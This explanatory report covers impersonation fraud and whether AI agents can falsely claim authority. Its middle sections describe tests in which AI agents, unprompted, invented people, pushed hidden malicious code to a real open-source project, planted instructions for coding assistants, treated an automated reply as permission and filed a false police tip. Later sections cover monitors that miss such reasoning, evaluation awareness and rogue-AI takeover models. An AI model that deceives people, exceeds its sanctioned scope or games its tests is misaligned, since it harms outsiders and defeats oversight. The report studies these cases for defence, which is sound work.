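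The same cable described a separate campaign that did not use an imitated voice. From April 2025, hackers whom technology companies linked to Russian intelligence posed as an invented State Department official and tried to connect an outside application to the Gmail accounts of scholars and activists. The campaign closely resembles an attack on Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia, which the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab investigated. That attack was the best-documented success against a prominent target that year. The false official wrote politely to Giles over several weeks and copied in several addresses at the real state.gov domain, so that colleagues seemed to be reading the exchange. Giles followed the instructions, and the hackers got into his email.

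### What a cloned voice changes

A voice used to be useful evidence of identity, because a stranger could not easily sound like a finance director to someone who had worked with him for years. Goldman reports that commercial services can now read out any text in a person's voice using 15 to 30 seconds of recorded speech. Most senior officials and executives have published far more than that.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested whether listeners notice cloned voices. Listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the synthetic ones only about 60% of the time.

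Lavan and colleagues, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared real voices with two kinds of synthetic voice. Listeners judged 62% of the real recordings to be human, against 58% of the clones and 41% of the synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person. The gap between 62% and 58% is too small to help much in detecting a clone. If half of the calls an employee receives use cloned voices, and she accepts every voice that sounds human to her, 52% of the calls she accepts will be real (0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.58)), compared with 50% if she accepted calls at random.

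The listeners in these experiments mostly heard strangers, and a colleague or daughter of the speaker might do better. But the listeners knew that some of the voices might be synthetic, while someone who answers the phone at work usually suspects nothing. Cloning software has also improved since the researchers made their recordings. The FBI advises people to listen for odd word choices and lag, but acknowledges in the same warnings that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person. On this evidence, the advice to listen closely is of little use.

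Cloning also makes each attempt cheaper. In a hypothetical case where each call costs $26 in time and equipment, a caller who takes $26,000 per success, the average loss in the FBI's September figures, breaks even if one call in 1,000 succeeds. If software cuts the cost to 26 cents, one in 100,000 is enough. The true average loss may be lower, because victims who lose small sums may be less likely to complain. At the lower cost, a criminal can afford to call people who will almost certainly hang up, including employees of firms too small for a skilled impostor to have bothered with.

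Cloning a voice does not give a criminal control of a telephone number already on file. A foreign minister's aide who calls the State Department's usual number will reach the State Department, even after a convincing fake voicemail. Contacting head office exposed the Arup fraud in the same way. To intercept a callback, a criminal must also take over the line, for example through a SIM swap, in which he persuades a telephone company to move someone's number to his own device. IC3 received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 32,424 about government impersonation. Families can also agree on a secret word, as the FBI recommends, because a criminal cannot learn the word from a recording in which nobody says it.

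AI systems may also become better at talking people out of these checks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Impersonation differs from this kind of persuasion because an impostor needs the victim to believe that he holds an office, whereas a canvasser's reasons for donating are equally good whoever gives them. Greater persuasiveness would help an impostor most with an employee who is free to decide whether to call back, and much less against a payment system that will not release money until a second person has made the call.

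### Caller authentication, penalties and delays

Telephone companies can authenticate calls much as mail systems authenticate email. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which American regulators have required large companies to use since 2021, the company where a call starts adds a digital signature and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The top grade, A, means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The receiving company verifies the signature and can block or label doubtful calls. Older telephone equipment can't carry the signatures, and a company that passes on a call from abroad can usually give it only the lowest grade.

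The system works only if phone companies grade calls accurately. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Caller ID showed the number of a local Democratic official. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had given the calls an A. It later agreed to pay $1 million, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The FCC has kept taking action against telephone companies that ignored government impostors on their networks. Spoofing has continued despite the technology and the fines, as the faked FBI numbers in Boston, Newark and Albany show.

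India has a more encouraging figure. In October 2024 it began blocking calls from abroad that displayed Indian numbers, and the government said the system stopped 13.5 million of them in its first 24 hours. In the first two months of 2025, reported digital arrest losses ran about a third below the average pace of 2024. The blocking may have helped, but Modi's warning came in the same month, two months is a short period, and late complaints may have raised the total. Fraudsters can also move to WhatsApp, where they need no Indian number.

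The FTC's Impersonation Rule, finalised in 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties in court from people who pose as governments or businesses. By mid-2026 it had brought a dozen actions and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. Americans reported losing about $1.9 billion to government and business impersonators in 2025, so the money obtained is less than 4% of one year's reported losses. The defendants include a tax-relief firm that allegedly posed as the tax authority and companies selling debt relief and health insurance. The FTC can find such businesses and take them to court, unlike an anonymous caller abroad. Losses to government impersonators rose after the rule took effect. They might have risen faster without it, but there is no good evidence that the rule has reduced the number of calls.

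Bank delays address isolation more directly, because they give the victim time away from the caller. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore went further in July 2025 and allowed the police to order a bank to restrict the account of someone who still believes the fraudster and insists on paying. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of how much money either measure has saved. A delay works less well if the caller has told the victim what to say to the bank, or can keep him frightened for three days, as some callers did in the Indian cases.

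The simplest public advice is about what officials are not authorised to do. In June 2026 the FTC and other agencies ran a campaign called Never Ever, about things that governments and businesses will never do. No American official has the power to demand payment by telephone in gift cards, cryptocurrency or gold, so anyone who knows this can refuse without working out who is calling.

The FBI does sometimes call people, though some remember a simpler version of the advice, that it never does. In an operation called Level Up, FBI agents contact people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, many of whom have not yet realised it. The FBI says the operation has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. The agents call without warning to talk about people's savings, which is also how many of the frauds begin, so an agent who wants to be believed should ask the person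 to hang up and call the field office.

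## AI agents and false identities, 2025 to 2026

A person who has already decided to deceive somebody can use a cloned voice to do it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running software and sending messages, raise two further problems: a person can deceive an agent by falsely claiming authority, and an agent can invent a false identity itself.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage while claiming to do defensive security work. The security firm CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August 2026, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

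A model that receives such a claim is in a worse position than an employee who receives a fake police email. Real security testers ask for much the same help as attackers, the claim is only typed text, and the model usually has no phone number on file to call to verify it.

In those cases people told the lies. In July 2026 an AI agent told several that nobody had asked it to tell.

### The tests of July 2026

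The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to see the most the models could do.

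On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found records of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
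| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the two models' totals, since AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent.

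That agent was looking for a way into the simulated network, but its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. It searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise, and coincidental matches led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with AISI, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent offered a change containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, a program with public code that strangers can offer to improve.

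The agent posed as a human user and emailed the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then invented a second person who claimed to have reviewed the change and recommended it. It also planted hidden instructions meant for the developers' AI coding assistants.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, reviewed the change and publicly warned that it was malicious. The agent argued with him from both accounts and altered the code to hide what it had done. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt himself when both accounts disagreed with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites his interview with Reuters. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

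Like the fake colleagues in the Arup video call, the second account made one party look like several people who agreed. Demir got past this by testing the code, which he could do without knowing who owned either account. Similarly, the nurses who recognised a dangerous dose of Valium could refuse it no matter who was on the telephone. Few requests are this easy to test, though. A company can run code in an isolated environment to see whether it does harm, but it can't do that with a police request for a customer's address.

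AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that AISI also called this the first time it had seen deception of such severity "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world".

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

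In August AISI described the evidence on this as mixed. At one point in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, Mythos 5 wrote that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews. Yet it apparently went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

A chain of thought is useful evidence, but taking it at face value had already misled Anthropic. In July the company disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, and suggested that the models had believed the targets were simulated. That September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had said.

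AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the AISI incident on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

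With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue, it attacked anyway, and did so in every sample even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate at which the model would ignore the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, but the explicit prohibition still changed its behaviour far more than the facts about the maintainer did.

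Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. But a human developer who uses Claude to write code would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic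 models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Two findings count against the explanation that Mythos 5 leaned towards "simulated" out of habit, without any motive, because it had mostly met simulated targets in tests. As the task went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support the shift. And in its September study of a different Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the evidence as coming from a real system, though a fixed habit should have affected them too.

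Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same AISI run that Järviniemi and colleagues studied. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replayed the run many times from different points without real internet access.

| Start of the replay | What Anthropic changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early, before the attack | Nothing | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays |
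| Early, before the attack | Added a note to the model's own reasoning that its actions might harm real people | It began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | It stopped on its own in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Edited the record to show that the developers were real | It stopped in 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the agent had a kind of "momentum". Timing could explain why the drop from 83% to 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that facts about the maintainer made no difference. AISI intervened when the agent was about to submit its code, after it had planned the attack, and Anthropic's late replays gave a similar result. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because the early and late edits also differed in content. One put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, and the other supplied facts.

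Neither study can establish what the agent "knew" as a court might for a person. Together they make it unlikely that a simple mistake about the targets caused the attack, because correcting the mistake during the attack hardly changed what the agent did.

### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its chain of thought when it did not.

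| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
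| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met an obstacle and might go further if the attack were easier.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 in this test. They also did better when Anthropic replayed the July run, where none of the three tested (Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and an internal research model) launched the attack in more than 13% of replays, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

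The evidence that training contributed to the improvement comes mainly from Anthropic's September study. It found that biased reasoning had generally declined across the company's released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning on a test the company had kept separate. Anthropic's hypothesis is that this training may account for some of the improvement. The reasons in the table are consistent with that, since Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly stopped on the ground that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

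But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested would have good reason to write the same thing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to training. If the newer models behave well because they have recognised the test, they might behave worse in real work that does not look like one.

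AISI's researchers had no access to the details of how Anthropic trained its models, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the explanation that favours its newer products. The two explanations are also compatible, and the existing results can't show how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and measure whether its behaviour changes.

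*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has published too little about this effect. Anthropic examines the internal states of its models for signs that awareness of a test has influenced a choice. It reported such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, the company gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

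The rates also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's September reconstruction of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less for delivering malicious code in AISI's scenarios. The two tests used different situations and counted different actions, so the results are compatible. Because the rates depend so much on the test, none of these percentages is the chance that a model will attack someone in ordinary use.

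### Permissive tests and ordinary identities

AISI's set-up made the July incident more likely. The agents had open internet access and no classifiers, and nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people. The mistaken instructions left some agents with no permitted way to finish the task, although AISI notes that others with the instructions they needed acted the same way.

Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5, a Claude model it has released generally, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Its September tests showed that a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after the event would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Like an employee who checks a suspicious email by calling the number in it, such a monitor relies on the source it is meant to check. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour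 reliably.

Clearer instructions help but may not be enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers in simulated tests. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed, local targets, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere. These results are hard to interpret because, in AISI's October scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated.

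Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). A vague automatic message could not authorise an attack on outsiders.

In the July incident, the agent posed as an ordinary user and an independent reviewer, not as a police officer, an official defender or anyone else in office. An open-source project takes suggestions from strangers, so the agent did not have to get past a callback, a vetted portal or a list of authorised requesters. The incident shows that an agent can invent people without being told to and keep up the deception when challenged, but it provides no evidence that a rogue AI system could pass the checks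 that companies apply to officials.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that, during a test, another Claude model had used the Philadelphia police's tip form to send them an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model did not claim to be a police officer. Detecting and reporting the false tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

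## Whether a rogue AI system could pass as an authorised defender

The AI agent in AISI's July 2026 test needed only two invented people to get an open-source project to listen to it. A company would presumably want better evidence before sharing attack records with a system that claimed to be hunting a rogue AI, or shutting down an account at that system's request. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether law-abiding AI systems could hold off one that breaks the law, and the answer depends partly on how good that evidence is.

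### The optimistic argument and its critics

One reason for optimism comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a contest between AI systems with their own aims and people who have equally capable AI they can trust. He suggested that a group of people with similar resources could copy whatever strategy the first side uses to gain influence, and gain about as much. People start with nearly all the resources, so they should end with nearly all the influence.

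Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption fails to the extent that a rogue system gains by theft and its opponents refuse to steal, because they are declining to copy one of its strategies. In the discussion of his essay, he also worried that people would give resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. A rogue system could make it seem so by impersonating a defender, and each transfer would reduce the defenders' share while increasing its own. Suppose that law-bound defenders and their allies control 99% of some resource and a rogue system controls 1%. If it tricks them out of ten percentage points, their advantage falls from 99:1 to about 8:1.

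Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He thought destroying things is easier than protecting them, and that careful people would be reluctant to authorise aggressive or illegal measures even if they had powerful AI to carry them out. A rogue system can lie and steal, and doesn't have to reconcile many people with different beliefs before it acts. Optimists reply that people will be hostile to unverified AI systems, and more so to any they catch lying.

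Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that the law would both limit and help a defensive AI. People or companies would own the AI and answer for what it did, so it could not operate outside the law. If it worked for a private security company, it could protect the company's clients' computers but do little elsewhere. If it worked for a police force, it could act only after someone had broken the law, and only on its own state's territory. However, a defender could lawfully obtain advantages such as money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain.

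Institutions do cooperate with defenders. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, for example, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or improve ways of doing so. A rogue AI system could not openly apply for those credits.

Other writers doubt that such help would arrive in time. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while its abilities grow exponentially. An essay in the newsletter The Real AI, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, describes an exercise in Washington in which the players shut down AI systems around the world after one went rogue. The shutdown took a few months, by which time a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with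 it, and they largely agreed that they would probably lose. The writer thinks that defending systems might have to be "unencumbered enough" to match a rogue one. The exercise is evidence only of what informed people expect, since no actual AI outwitted them.

A sufficiently powerful system might not need human institutions at all. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, responds to the hope that AI systems will keep human law because they need it to deal with one another. It argues that they might coordinate without including humans, or that one system might come to dominate the rest. A system that powerful would have no reason to impersonate a defender, and withholding cooperation from it would achieve very little. The optimistic argument therefore applies mainly to a weaker system that still has to get computers, money and information from people.

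*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines how AI agents outside anyone's control might pay for the computers they run on. METR considered business email compromise as a source of income and estimated that even a small share of it could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Five per cent of the losses from this fraud that the FBI recorded in 2025 would be about $150 million. The fraud consists largely of research and correspondence, which suits a language model, and a criminal agent doesn't need to win customers from honest firms. METR did not make the scenario a priority at the time, and its analysis predates the agents of 2026. The analysis also concerns deceiving companies into thinking they are paying a supplier, which is simpler than posing as their protector.

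### From a credential to lasting cooperation

A rogue system posing as a defender would have to obtain a credential, make a plausible request, pass any check that followed, and keep the institution cooperating for as long as it needed help.

Teenagers have obtained police email accounts, so a capable AI system could probably get one too. It could buy one from the same sellers, though there appears to be no public case of an AI system doing so on its own initiative. But a stolen account would be less useful for getting a regular supply of attack reports than for getting a customer's address. Companies expect records requests from unfamiliar police forces, whereas an arrangement to share attack reports regularly usually begins with a contract and people who know one another.

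An AI system's clearest advantage would be in writing the request. A model that knew the relevant law could avoid the mistakes in the requests to Revolut, in any major language, so institutions could no longer rely on clumsy paperwork to expose an impostor. The system would still have to ask for something that the office it was impersonating might need. A request for details of a national power grid would still need explaining if it came from a small-town police station's genuine mailbox.

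A callback to a number already on file would be about as hard for an AI system to get past as for a human impostor. Some other checks would be harder for an AI system, because a person can collect a security key from the post or show a passport to a camera. The system would have to fake the camera image or find someone to help. It could pay an accomplice, who might not know who was paying them, but the police could arrest and question the accomplice.

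None of this protects an institution that doesn't check properly, like the roughly one in five that failed the tests with false requests for personal data.

How long the impostor must keep up the pretence depends on the help it wants.

| Help given to a supposed defender | What could expose the impostor | What it keeps after exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One file of customer records | An audit comparing the request with the real agency's records | The whole file |
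| Suspension of someone's account | A complaint from the account's owner | Nothing, once the company restores the account, but the owner has lost time |
| A continuing supply of attack reports | A regular call to the agency that supposedly receives them | The reports already sent |
| Access to a restricted AI model | Monitoring of what the account does | Any code or findings already copied |

If an institution gives data to an impostor, discovering the deception later won't recover the data. When the impostor needs continuing help, the institution has more chances to notice. Suppose the impostor has a 20% chance of being discovered each month. The chance that it is still undiscovered falls to 33% after five months (0.8⁵) and 7% after a year. This calculation assumes that someone checks the arrangement afresh each month. If the same employee renews it every month because it was in order the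 month before, the chance of discovery may stay close to zero.

A rogue system would benefit especially from getting a real defender's account suspended. This would be a version of the false freeze request that Matt Donahue of Kodex warned about. A hosting company that suspends a server at the request of an unverified "defender" could be switching off the machine that was tracking the impostor.

### Many institutions at once

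A human gang has a limited number of people who can write a convincing letter in Polish or discuss Brazilian procedure. An AI system could run many copies of itself, each writing to a different institution in that institution's language, including on local public holidays.

Suppose a rogue system writes to 1,000 institutions and 1% comply. It succeeds ten times. Now suppose it writes to them one after another, 5% of recipients recognise the fraud and warn the rest, and the first warning stops the campaign. It then reaches about 20 institutions per campaign and averages one success per five campaigns.

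The warnings would be much less useful if all 1,000 messages went out within an hour, because ten institutions might send their data before anyone had read a warning. But if the impostor wanted continuing help, those ten could still check again and stop cooperating. Sending every request at once therefore suits a thief who wants one file from each victim much better than a false defender who needs continuing help.

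Sending many requests also leaves traces. A thousand letters from one stolen mailbox will attract attention sooner than one letter, and using many mailboxes means stealing or buying many. Recipients can compare case numbers, reply addresses and the accounts the sender asks about with each other, even when every letter is worded differently. Some of this sharing already happens, because Kodex screens requests for dozens of companies. A system for sharing warnings must also check who sends them, since a rogue system could use it to denounce a real agency as an impostor.

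### Verified-defender programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic already have to decide whether someone who claims to be a defender is one, because both limit what the public can do with their models in computer security and relax those limits for people they have vetted. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for customers who could show they were defenders. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. Anthropic moved from one level of access to three in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

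In the table below, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a particular flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from several general models on defensive work, such as malware analysis |
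| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, penetration testing and exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming that flaws are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, attack tools and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

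An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI switches off password logins and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a thief with only the password or access to the owner's email can't get in. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval and stronger checks. An organisation that uses GPT-6 Cyber, one of the Daybreak Red models, through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from an approved internet address.

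Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

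This is much better than a typed claim to be a security tester, which the GTG-1002 hackers gave Claude in 2025. It is also more than many companies ask of a police officer who wants a customer's address. A false defender could register a company, as Rimasauskas did in Latvia, but it would need to prepare for at least a year and find certified people whose names would pass a search. Some requirements are weaker. For example, organisations attest to their own security controls, so that check relies on the honesty of the person attesting.

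The programmes check authentication more thoroughly than authorisation. In-house testing teams must confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The teams are making a promise about future tests on systems whose owners Anthropic may not know. OpenAI likewise forbids members to test systems without permission and makes them responsible for staying within what was permitted.

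Law enforcement credentials also carry less weight here than they do in a request for records. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the company takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes. The company also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

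#### What a stolen membership would open

Stealing an existing membership would avoid the vetting. With a Red Team membership, a thief could have a leading model write exploits that it would refuse to write for the public. Both companies say that some safeguards remain, and Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. The membership wouldn't give the thief a right to enter anybody's computers or oblige a bank to answer the thief's letters. A rogue AI system with better hacking skills than the restricted model would gain very little from it, while a weaker system could gain a lot.

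Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Under Anthropic's rules for Defense Access, the keys that programs use to reach the model last no more than seven days, and from 15 December 2026 this tier will not allow such keys at all. A thief who controls a logged-in member's computer may not need a key, so Anthropic also has to watch what each account does.

The developer can detect misuse and withdraw access because the model runs on servers that it or its cloud partners control. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain data so that it can detect misuse, but some organisations are exempt, which leaves investigators less to read afterwards. Anthropic can restrict or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's public guide to Daybreak sets out no procedure for withdrawing a membership, though the company can presumably disable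 one as quickly as any other account. Withdrawing access stops further use but does not retrieve an exploit that the thief has already copied.

Security firms also use these models on behalf of customers. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partner keeps access to the model rather than passing it to the customer. An impostor that tricked one of these firms into accepting it as a client would therefore receive reports, and possibly repairs, on systems it claimed to own. The firm would have to verify that claim, which it can do by asking the system's real owner.

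### Credentials for AI agents

The developers' programmes vet people and organisations. If a defender is an AI agent, a hosting company that receives its request will want to know whose agent it is and what it is authorised to do.

Chan and colleagues proposed an answer to the first question in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information such as who deployed it and any past incidents. Someone dealing with the system could look up this information and would know where to complain.

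*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) addresses permission by building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. Suppose Ana Ruiz, a hospital's head of computer security, sends an agent to fetch the login records of the hospital's servers from a hosting company. The agent presents a token that identifies Ruiz, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that connects the two and limits the task. The delegation token might let the agent read three days of records, expire at six o'clock that evening, and forbid the agent to change anything or pass the task to another agent.

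The hosting company verifies the signatures and compares the request with the limits. If the agent asks for another customer's records, the company's software refuses, however persuasive the explanation. If Ruiz learns that someone has tampered with the agent, she can revoke the delegation without disabling her own account. This is more complicated if the agent is allowed to recruit other agents, because she must then be able to cancel every permission that descends from the one she gave.

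In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and invited comments on how organisations could apply existing standards to these agents. Companies in different countries would need to accept the same credentials before a defending agent could rely on them in an emergency.

#### What a signature proves

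By verifying a signature, the hosting company can check that a request was signed with the right key and hasn't been altered, but not what the agent intends to do. An agent that wants to copy the hospital's patient files can produce a valid signature if it holds the same key as an agent that wants to protect the hospital.

More elaborate credentials have the same limit. Specialised hardware can verify which program a computer is running, so a company might use it to confirm that an agent is a particular version of a particular model. But in AISI's simulated scenarios, the same model, Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in some runs and not in others, so confirming its identity would not have shown whether it would do so in a given run.

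A rogue system therefore might not need to impersonate an authorised defender, because it might already be one. Barten and Martin imagine LogiCore-7, an AI that passes its safety tests, is deployed in a logistics network and secretly tries to increase its own control. It copies itself onto other systems and describes this as fault tolerance. Like a corrupt police officer, it has a real role and valid credentials, and if an institution called its operator to check, the operator would confirm both.

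In the story, outside monitors catch LogiCore-7 because it uses too much computing power and probes networks that have nothing to do with its work. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that real monitors would succeed, but it does suggest watching for behaviour that an agent's task doesn't explain. A narrow delegation makes such behaviour easier to recognise, since an agent with permission to read three days of records has no reason to be copying itself. An expiry date on the delegation limits how long the agent can go on if nobody notices.

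### The cost to honest defenders

Checks are needed to keep out impostors and account thieves, but they also hinder legitimate defenders. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is making Red Team applications take longer. It also warns that its filters may still block permitted work after approval. According to OpenAI, an individual who loses every security key and recovery key for a Daybreak account may never get the account back.

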